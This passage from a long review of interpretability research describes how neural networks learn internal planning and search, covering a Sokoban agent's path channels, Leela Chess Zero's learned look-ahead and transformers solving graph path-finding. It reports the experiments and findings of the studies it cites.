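If the path channels hold the plan, wiping their memory should do more harm than wiping that of other channels. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues reset chosen channels by setting their stored values to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 percent, while resetting the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. There are more path channels, but resetting a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

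The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with edits based on probes:

| What they edited | Actions changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Both | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels that spread the next move over the board | 99.7% |
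| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores provide little evidence about planning, because those channels come after the plan and lead almost directly to the output. For box movements, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The gain for the agent's movements is much larger. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this gain to the probe also giving weight to channels that vary with the plan but do not affect the action.

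A stricter test is whether knowing the mechanism lets researchers repair a failure. The kernels work on a board of any size, but the output layer fits only 10 by 10 squares. In 2024, the group replaced that layer with a small readout of the next action, and the network could then solve some much larger levels. But it solved simple zig-zag corridors only on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, no matter how much extra time it had.

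This happens because each extension of a path slightly weakens the signal in the path channels, so a long path fades before its two ends meet. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's state by a constant, without further training. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had previously managed only at 20 by 20. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports the success at 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. The factor must be large enough to keep long paths from fading but small enough that the network can still abandon bad paths.

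To see whether the mechanism was specific to one network, the group examined four more, trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic labeling method, they found an average of about 27 channels for box movements and 7 for agent movements across the five networks. All five networks had similar extension kernels, and most showed the expected pattern of competition. This evidence is weaker than that from the first network because the automatic labels only partly matched the manual ones.

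The competition appears early in training. In the first network, the competition's pattern of weights was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps, and later training mostly strengthened it.

### Compared with textbook bidirectional search

Like a bidirectional search, the DRC works from both a box and a target until the two paths meet. The extension kernels correspond to a search program's rules for which squares it can reach next, and the spread of negative values corresponds to backtracking.

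In a textbook program for Sokoban, each entry in the queue or the visited list is normally a complete arrangement of the agent and all the boxes. The network has no such lists. It stores directions on squares and updates the whole board at once instead of processing one arrangement at a time.

The network also has no measure of a path's length. Breadth-first bidirectional search counts steps and can guarantee a shortest route, but the network usually chooses a shorter path only because that path's two ends connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two unfinished paths in the network's state, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long path and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

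Training penalized every step, so the network's preference differs slightly from what it was rewarded for. The group cites this preference to argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that uses internal search to pursue a goal of its own.

In 2024, the group concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. A probe had found no stored values for the competing plans, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not those where A* has to examine more positions. The later account offers an explanation for the missing values. Paths compete through the strength of their activity at each square, which works somewhat like a value but does not belong to any complete plan.

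The network generates alternative paths, considers them at the same time and drops those that end at a wall, so it performs search in the sense used here. Its search lacks the textbook method's guarantees, and the network still fails on more than half of the hard levels.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, which they describe as not very useful. But wiping the memory of the non-path channels, which include these 21, still lowered the solve rate. The clear patterns of the extension kernels are averages, and most individual kernels differ from the ideal, often because the pattern is shifted or covers an extra square or two.

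Much of the explanation concerns one box at a time, while the levels have four. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, turning to a second and then returning to the first. The explanation does not cover how the network decides when to switch, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes leads to a different and worse plan.

The group traced this mechanism only in DRCs, but probes suggest that other networks also build their plans gradually. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' method to two related networks that run through their layers only once per move. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. A network can therefore spread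 its planning over several moves.

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained a transformer that has no memory between moves and repeats the same block of layers, up to 16 times, until its choice of action settles. They used a solver to find the shortest solutions for 50,000 levels and trained probes to predict the pushes in those solutions. Between the first and the sixteenth repetition, accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent for the next push, but only from 27 to 30 percent for the sixteenth push ahead. In levels the network solved, it used about 6 repetitions when few pushes remained and more than 10 when many did. The probes show a plan forming, but the researchers did not test whether altering it would change the agent's moves.

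AI systems can now do part of this kind of analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the main results of Bush and colleagues, whose paper Chung co-wrote, into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 75.8 percent of them on average. The agents were better at training probes than at using them to change the network's behavior, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

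## Chess: learned look-ahead inside a network and programmed search around it

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, combines a trained network with a programmed search. Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned from rewards alone, Leela's network learns to predict the results of the search. Researchers have found that the network also looks ahead when it runs without the search, although this look-ahead does not always determine its choice of move.

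### How the search and the network divide the work

For each position, the network produces a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and a value, which predicts a win, draw or loss. A programmed procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. It repeats four steps, often hundreds of times:

1. Start at the current position and choose one move after another until a new position comes up.
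2. Run the network on the new position.
3. Pass the value back along the path, switching its sign at every move, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.
4. Add one visit to each move on the path.

The engine then plays the move with the most visits. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for step 1. At each position, the search picks the move *a* with the highest

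*Q*(*a*) + *c P*(*a*) √(Σ *N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q* is the average value the search has found so far in positions after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and Σ *N* is the total number of visits for all moves. *c* controls how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 2, and the search has visited a quiet move 15 times and a sacrifice once. The quiet move has a probability of 0.8 and an average value of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.6. The sacrifice has a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.3, but it scores 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.7, so the search tries it next. If the search then finds a forced checkmate after the sacrifice, the sacrifice's average value rises and it receives most of the remaining visits.

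People programmed this loop, the rules of chess and the exact scores for checkmates and draws. The network supplies only the move probabilities and the values of new positions. During training, the engine plays against itself, and the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits. If 93 of 100 visits went to the sacrifice, its target probability is 0.93. The value output learns to predict the result of the game.

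The network therefore has to predict in a single pass what the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find. Any look-ahead it learns is partly distilled from the hand-written search code. But the network is trained on visit counts, which contain only the search's conclusions and not the tree that led to them.

### Future moves inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of Leela's networks without the search. The network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, had learned from the search results of an earlier network. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and a move's score depends only on the final numbers at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network would also store future moves at their squares.

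They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a known best line of play, at least three moves long. A move here is one turn by one player, so the third move is the player's second. They then applied three filters:

- They removed puzzles in which a small network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 percent, because a heuristic might be enough to find such a move.
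- They kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50 percent.
- They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the third move would be predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. In 83 percent of the puzzles, as in this one, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because the player has sacrificed a piece.

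The main experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers created an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that made the winning move bad but hardly affected the small network's output. They then ran the large network on the original board, but replaced the numbers at one square in one layer with those it had computed for the altered board.

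The largest effect came from the altered square in early layers and from the square where the first move lands in late layers. In the layers between, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) stood out. Replacing its numbers in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

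The researchers also found a link that carries this information to the first move. In one attention head of layer 12, the landing square of the first move often takes information from the landing square of the third. The researchers set this one attention weight to zero, leaving the rest of the network's roughly 1.5 million unchanged. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

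Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A "rook head", for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from reading the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

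Finally, they trained a probe that received the landing square of the first move and had to predict the third move. It reached 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a network with random weights, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, because the network contains information about a later move and that information affects which move it chooses now. The results apply to difficult positions that the network solves. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The researchers followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test for search.

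### Further ahead, and along two lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but higher than for probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square also affected the first move, strongly in some types of position and hardly at all in others.

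The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move. It responds most when the opponent captures on the square where the player's piece has just landed and the player then moves to a different square, whether at the start of the line or two moves later. It matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines.

To test whether the network considers alternative moves, Cruz selected 609 puzzles where it gave two roughly equal first moves a probability of about 50 percent each. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network thus seems to choose between the two moves based on where both lines lead, which is part of what a search does.

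Unlike the work on Sokoban, which showed how a network generates paths, these experiments do not show how the network generates the lines. Cruz also leaves open whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A head that reacts to "capture here, then move there" could have learned a common tactical pattern from millions of games. It would still be using information about later moves, but it might fail in positions where the pattern is misleading.

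### Correct moves that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues examined how the network's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point, passed the result to the part that produces the move probabilities, and had the resulting players compete. On the Elo scale for chess ratings, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 percent. With the layers numbered 0 to 14, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,117 after layer 11. It then rose to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output.

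Yet the full network fails on some puzzles for which an earlier layer has the right answer. With the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the player's later moves once the correct earlier ones had been played. In 45.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

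In one position, the player can force checkmate in two turns by first capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The table lists the probabilities of this move and three losing moves at several points in the network.

| Point in the network | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
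| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning capture already ranks first after layer 0, probably because early layers tend to favor captures of any kind rather than because of look-ahead. The losing capture on h2 ranks second. Layer 12, which contains the link from the third move to the first, clearly separates the two captures. The last two layers then shift the probability to quiet moves, and the network plays queen to c8, which loses.

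The look-ahead still had an effect at that point. Cutting the single link in layer 12 reduced the final probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. The network's value output also favored the winning move, giving the player a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the capture on f1 and 0.3 percent after queen to c8.

The earlier experiments gave similar results across the forgotten puzzles:

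- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect.
- Cutting the link in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, about as often as in solved ones.
- Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

Sources other than look-ahead also contribute to these answers. The researchers also cut the link in puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after layer 13. The winning move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, different links or simpler preferences were enough to keep the move in first place.

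In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, while in 68.3 percent the network chooses a quiet move. The researchers therefore suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the handwritten formulas with which Stockfish 8, a version of the leading conventional chess engine from 2016, scores features such as king safety and threats. For each feature *c*, they calculated the average change over all legal moves *m*, weighted by their probabilities *π*:

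Δ*c* = Σₘ *π*(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)]

If a move with a probability of 0.9 improves king safety by 20 points and another with a probability of 0.1 reduces it by 50, the weighted average change is 18 − 5 = 13. In the last layers, the probabilities shifted toward moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift, an intervention called steering. They calculated which change in the network's activity would most strengthen its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and applied the opposite change to every square after layer 13. With steering, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped much less.

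This supports the explanation but does not isolate the cause. The same steering solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore overridden answers. In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push toward such moves should help. The researchers found that a feature's link to these moves explains part of its steering effect, but the features for threats worked better than this link predicts. They did not identify the weights that produce the preference.

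Even so, cutting the link shows that a learned procedure can be present and causally active without determining the output. An analyst who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the network's move incorrectly in these positions. A wrong move therefore does not prove that the network lacks a procedure for finding the right one.

The last layer is still useful overall, since it adds almost 600 rating points. Without it, the network ranks the right move first in only 76.7 percent of the solved puzzles. Preferring safe moves is probably a good heuristic in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose.

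### What the programmed search corrects

The training method would not have rewarded these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. The network had probably never seen these positions, and it applied a preference that suits more common ones.

The complete engine's search can overcome this preference. The researchers limited the number of positions the engine could evaluate and counted how often it played the correct first move. They also tested a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the output.

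| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network | Forgotten puzzles solved, probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

If the network gives the winning move a low probability, the search takes longer to try it. Once it does, the values of the positions that follow outweigh the network's initial preference, a correction that is missing when the network plays without search.

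Networks can play chess very well without a programmed search several moves ahead. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations. A program had the network evaluate every legal move and played the one with the best evaluation. The program searched no deeper, but when the top five moves all had a winning chance above 99 percent, it used Stockfish to choose among them, because the network might otherwise have moved aimlessly without finishing the game.

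*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares those networks with a newer 191-million-weight network for Leela. The researchers trained the newer network on games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. Its design adjusts attention between squares to match how pieces move.

| Network | Choice of move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
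|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | Evaluate every legal move | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Monroe and colleagues | Highest probability | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Monroe and colleagues | Evaluate every legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |

Evaluating every legal move is a programmed one-step look-ahead. It raised the newer network's rating by 92 points and let the network solve more than half of the puzzles it had previously missed. This fits the finding that in 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose.

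A better network also improves the full engine. Leela with its search gained more than 100 points when the new network replaced an older one of similar size. Versions with the new design won three online tournaments that included Stockfish, and beat Stockfish in the final of one.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) measures how much search adds to the same network, which these comparisons do not. It uses a transformer with 2.7 billion weights, designed like a language model but trained only on text records of board games. The model writes out the legal moves, their values and the resulting positions, so even the rules of the game are learned. In what the researchers call external search, a program runs the Monte Carlo loop and calls the model for everything else.

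Without search, the model had an estimated chess rating of 2,923. This rose to 2,988 with 100 passes through the loop, 3,157 with 1,000 and 3,209 with 2,000. Stockfish at its highest setting, with two seconds per move, was rated 3,474. Ratings from different studies are not comparable. For example, the network from Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2,926 here, over 600 points higher than in the previous table. The estimates for the model with search also do not account for its speed, and it was too slow for the fast games on which the scale is based.

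In internal search, the model writes out the search tree and then outputs its move, without a program running the search. Schultz and colleagues trained it on trees that a program had built by expanding the five best moves in each position and labeling the results with evaluations from engines such as Stockfish. Unlike Leela's network, the model therefore had search traces to imitate.

The prompt sets how many moves to consider in each position and how far to follow them. In a test on 5,980 positions, the model wrote a search tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time. Its playing strength rose with the size of the tree, up to the largest tested, which had four moves per position and a depth of two. In one position, the model first gave the highest value to a move that does not win. It then followed its three best candidates one step further and switched to the only winning move.

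## Path-finding in transformers: which method training arrives at

Unlike chess, path-finding has a short textbook method, breadth-first search, to compare with what a network has learned. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers to answer path-finding questions without written reasoning, and then examined how they computed the answers. The networks merged sets of reachable nodes, relied on the number of links at each node, or moved toward the destination in an abstract space, depending on the training data and the form of the question.

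### Sets that grow with each layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and trained it to name the next node on a path to the goal. The graphs had no cycles and at most 41 nodes. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a network has to follow to distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones. If the correct path has six links and every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is 2, because two steps are enough to rule out the wrong branches.

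In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer, so a rule that checks only nearby nodes would often be enough. To make such shortcuts useless, the researchers wrote a generator that builds a graph for any chosen lookahead, and they used every value up to 20 equally often. They also designed these "balanced" graphs so that simple heuristics would not reveal the answer.

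Each network had six layers and was trained on 883 million examples. A network trained on ordinary random graphs was inaccurate at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included some such cases. One trained on star graphs, in which chains of equal length lead out from the start, did fairly well on balanced graphs but worse on random graphs. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph.

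To find out how the trained transformer worked, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes weakened its answer. They then traced which parts of the input each important weight depended on. They did this for 2,000 graphs, and one method accounted for almost all of them. The same analysis did not find this method in an untrained network.

In this method, every node stores the set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, a node copies the set of another node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. All the nodes do this at the same time. On a chain of eight nodes, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8, the sets can grow like this:

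| After layer | Set at node 1 | Set at node 3 | Set at node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

In layer 3, node 1 copies the set 3–5 from node 3. In layer 4, it copies 5–8 from node 5 and has the whole chain. The distance covered can double with each layer, while breadth-first search from node 1 would examine the nodes one after another. The network does more total computation than the search, because it also computes sets for nodes irrelevant to the question.

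The trained network did not always merge the largest sets available. If every node in layer 3 copied from its immediate neighbor instead, node 1 would have only nodes 1–4 after that layer and 1–7 after the next, missing node 8. The network had more layers than its training graphs required, so training did not penalize these smaller merges. Saparov and colleagues use them to explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

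The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell toward zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training to find the solution. Letting the networks write out their search steps did not remove the difficulty with larger graphs either.

### Nine links in two layers

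Ye and colleagues used graphs with two-way links and gave each one to the network as a matrix *A*. The entry for nodes *i* and *j* is 1 if they are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. In the matrix power *A*ᵏ, the entry for *i* and *j* counts the ways to get from *i* to *j* in *k* steps, where a step can also mean staying put. This entry is positive exactly when *j* is at most *k* links from *i*.

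One layer of the simplified transformer can compute *A*³. Attention compares every row of the matrix with every other row, which amounts to *A* × *A*, and then uses the results to combine the rows, which multiplies by *A* again. The second layer does the same with *A*³ and produces *A*³ × *A*³ × *A*³ = *A*⁹. With *L* layers, the highest power of *A* it can reach is 3ᴸ.

On a chain of ten nodes, the two layers work like this:

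1. Node 1's row covers nodes 1–2, and node 3's row covers 2–4. The rows overlap at node 2, so node 1 copies from node 3 and now covers 1–4.
2. By now, node 7 covers 4–10. Its row overlaps with node 1's at node 4, so node 1 copies from node 7 and reaches node 10.

If the chain has an eleventh node, two layers are not enough. After the first layer, every row that includes node 11 starts at node 5 or later, so none overlaps with nodes 1–4, and the score for nodes 1 and 11 stays at zero.

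The range triples here, instead of doubling as in set-merging, because two nodes can match wherever their rows overlap. In other designs, the range grows at different rates. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs transformers that write out a search and, with *k* layers, look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links ahead as they do so, for *k* of at least 3.

Ye and colleagues also proved that their limit is exact. With any nonnegative weights, the simplified transformer with L layers fails on some graph whose diameter (the greatest distance between two connected nodes, counted in links along the shortest path) is 3ᴸ + 1. In experiments that also allowed negative weights, two-layer networks were reliable only for nodes up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks only for nodes up to 27 links apart.

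The same limit explains why training can favor the shortcut of counting links. Suppose two connected nodes are ten links apart. The two-layer matrix method gives them a score of zero, so training can reduce the error only by strengthening the shortcut, which gives high scores to pairs of nodes with many links. Training on disconnected pairs weakens the shortcut, because it gives them positive scores too.

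The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In a simple version of the error function that Ye and colleagues analyzed, a score *z* stands for a probability of 1 − exp(−*z*) that the nodes are connected. The derivative of the error with respect to the score is

1 − *R* / (1 − exp(−*z*)),

where *R* is 1 for connected nodes and 0 for disconnected ones. Training lowers the score if the derivative is positive and raises it if it is negative. For a disconnected pair, the derivative is always 1. A connected pair that already has a score of 3 gives −0.05 and has little influence, but one with a score of only 0.1 gives −9.5. A few connected pairs out of the network's reach can therefore outweigh many disconnected ones.

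Early in training, the algorithm and the shortcut both grow, because either can recognize the easy pairs. This phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps in a one-layer run. After that, the share of out-of-reach pairs determined which one prevailed. Removing graphs with such pairs restored the algorithm, though a small number of them did no harm.

Adding layers to the original network did not help, although three layers should be able to handle any graph of 20 nodes. The training graphs also need to include paths as long as the network can handle. A one-layer network, which can handle three links, did best overall when trained on graphs with diameters up to 3. With diameters up to 2, it failed on longer chains, and with diameters up to 4, it struggled even on the shorter ones. Choosing suitable graphs therefore requires measuring their diameters with a conventional path-finding program.

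### Moving through a graph's spectrum

Dijkstra's algorithm, the best-known textbook method for finding a shortest path, records the shortest distance found so far from the start to each node. It repeatedly takes the nearest unfinished node and updates the distances of its neighbors. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found no sign of this procedure in two-layer transformers that they trained to write out shortest paths. The graphs had 3 to 10 nodes, and the transformers reached 99.42 percent accuracy on graphs they had not seen in training. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

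The researchers concluded that the network gives each link a position in an abstract space, where links that are close in the graph are also close together. Mathematicians can calculate such positions from the normalized Laplacian, a matrix that here has a row and a column for every link. Its entries are 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ) where links *i* and *j* share a node, and 0 elsewhere. Here *d*ᵢ is the number of other links that share a node with link *i*.

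An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per link, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues together are the matrix's spectrum. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change gradually from one link to the next. For the rail map with seven stations, the eigenvector with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is:

| A–B | A–C | B–D | C–D | C–E | D–F | E–G | F–G |
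|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

To find a route from A to G, the method takes the link at each station whose value is closest to that of the links at G, which are both −0.54. At A, link A–C differs from −0.54 by 0.84 and A–B by 0.95, so the route goes to C. At C, the closest link is C–E, with a difference of 0.42. E–G then completes the shortest route, A–C–E–G. The method does not use a queue or compare whole routes.

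Cohen and colleagues wrote this method as a program called Spectral Line Navigation, which found shortest paths in 99.32 percent of the test cases. This result combines different settings, since one eigenvector was enough for about 80 percent of the graphs and they used more for the others.

The network appears to do something similar. In its second layer, some attention heads focus on the links at the current node and others on those at the destination, which are the links the method compares. The distances between links inside the network also resemble the calculated distances, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.93, though only 0.83 in the version with eight heads.

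The researchers also predicted that the network would need at least as many numbers per position as the graph has links. A ten-node graph can have up to 45 links. Networks with 64 numbers per position learned the task, but those with 32 did not. With 32, a network could still learn graphs with up to 25 links, but not 35.

The size test is the most demanding of these, because its prediction could have failed. But any method that stores each link separately might need about as much room. Cohen and colleagues did not move a link's position inside the network to see whether the route changed, so the evidence for the spectral method is correlational. Nearly equal accuracy is also weak evidence, since breadth-first search would score at least as well.

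Spectral navigation is a heuristic, because always choosing the closest link does not guarantee the shortest route. But unlike the straight-line heuristic, it should avoid a terminus just across a river from the destination if the only route between them is long, because the two would then be far apart in the spectral space.

A network's design also affects which method it learns. *MINAR* (2026) examined a graph neural network trained to predict shortest distances. In this kind of network, nodes exchange messages along the graph's links. It found a small group of components that carries out Bellman–Ford, a textbook algorithm that repeatedly updates each node's distance using those of its neighbors. The algorithm requires information to pass along links, which the network's design already allows. When the researchers trained such a network on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search together,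 they found that it used a shortcut.

### Graphs stored in the weights

In all these experiments, the network receives a new graph with each question. A network can also learn one fixed graph during training and then answer questions about it from memory. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers to say whether a path led from one node to another, given only the names of the two nodes, and tested them on pairs left out of training.

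The networks learned grids with one-way links almost perfectly. In a two-dimensional grid, each node has two coordinates, and a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, there is a path from (1, 2) to (3, 4) but not to (3, 1). A network that has worked out the nodes' coordinates can therefore tell whether a path exists by comparing the coordinates of two nodes, without following any links.

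Separate chains were harder to learn. With 100 nodes in ten chains, accuracy on the new pairs was only about 80 percent, and larger networks did no better. But the networks could learn 100 nodes in one or five chains, and they reached nearly 100 percent on ten chains when the graph had 200 nodes or more. The difficulty thus comes from having many short chains, not from disconnected graphs in general.

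The nodes of chains can be arranged in two dimensions, although Roy and Saparov suggest that chains are hard because no simple arrangement exists in a space with few dimensions. One coordinate is too few, because it would put all the nodes in a single order. With two, and fewer than 100 nodes per chain, the node at place *p* in chain *c* can have the coordinates (100*c* + *p*, −100*c* + *p*). Within a chain, both coordinates increase from one node to the next. Between chains, one increases and the other decreases, so the grid rule correctly gives no path. The networks failed to find this arrangement. Short chains also provide fewer connected pairs to learn from, which is consistent with the improvement with longer chains.

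Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025) found that transformers can learn many chains if the chains all start at the same node. They trained networks on the individual links of one large star graph and on some of its paths. The networks then had to name the first node on a branch when given its last node, for branches whose paths were not in training. They succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100 percent.

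The networks placed the first and last nodes of each branch close together, so they could find the answer in one comparison rather than following the links back from the end, which would take up to ten lookups in a row. This arrangement appeared even in networks trained only on single links. Networks failed when their nodes' positions were fixed at arbitrary values. In a simpler network, the positions matched eigenvectors of a Laplacian, as in the spectral method.

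### A limit of transformers or of their training?

A fixed number of layers does impose a limit, because Ye and colleagues' bound holds whatever the training data. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can compute in one pass. All six that apply to connectivity predict that no transformer of fixed size can solve it for graphs of every size, though three of the predictions depend on unproven conjectures. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on the task failed as the graphs grew, and so did five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off.

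But the small transformers also failed to learn to tell whether a single link was in the list, a task that takes no search and that the pretrained models could do. The small transformers were trained on at most 65,536 different examples, compared with the 883 million that Saparov and colleagues used. The failure on connectivity may therefore have more to do with training than with the theoretical limit.

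Star graphs provide clearer evidence that training matters. In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported that transformers given a star graph in the prompt failed to learn to write the path from its center to the end of a given branch. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes this failure to the usual training method, which always shows the network the correct nodes so far. The network can then find every node after the first one on the branch by looking up one link. Only the first requires tracing the branch, so very little of the training signal rewards doing so.

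Changing the training objective can solve this problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), an eight-layer transformer also learned to predict the order in which later nodes would appear. It was the only network tested that learned perfectly on stars with five branches of length five.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) reply directly to Saparov and colleagues. They distinguish between the ability to carry out a method and the ability to discover it. They trained networks to name only the first node on the correct branch and used a single branch length for each training run, so no network could start with easy cases.

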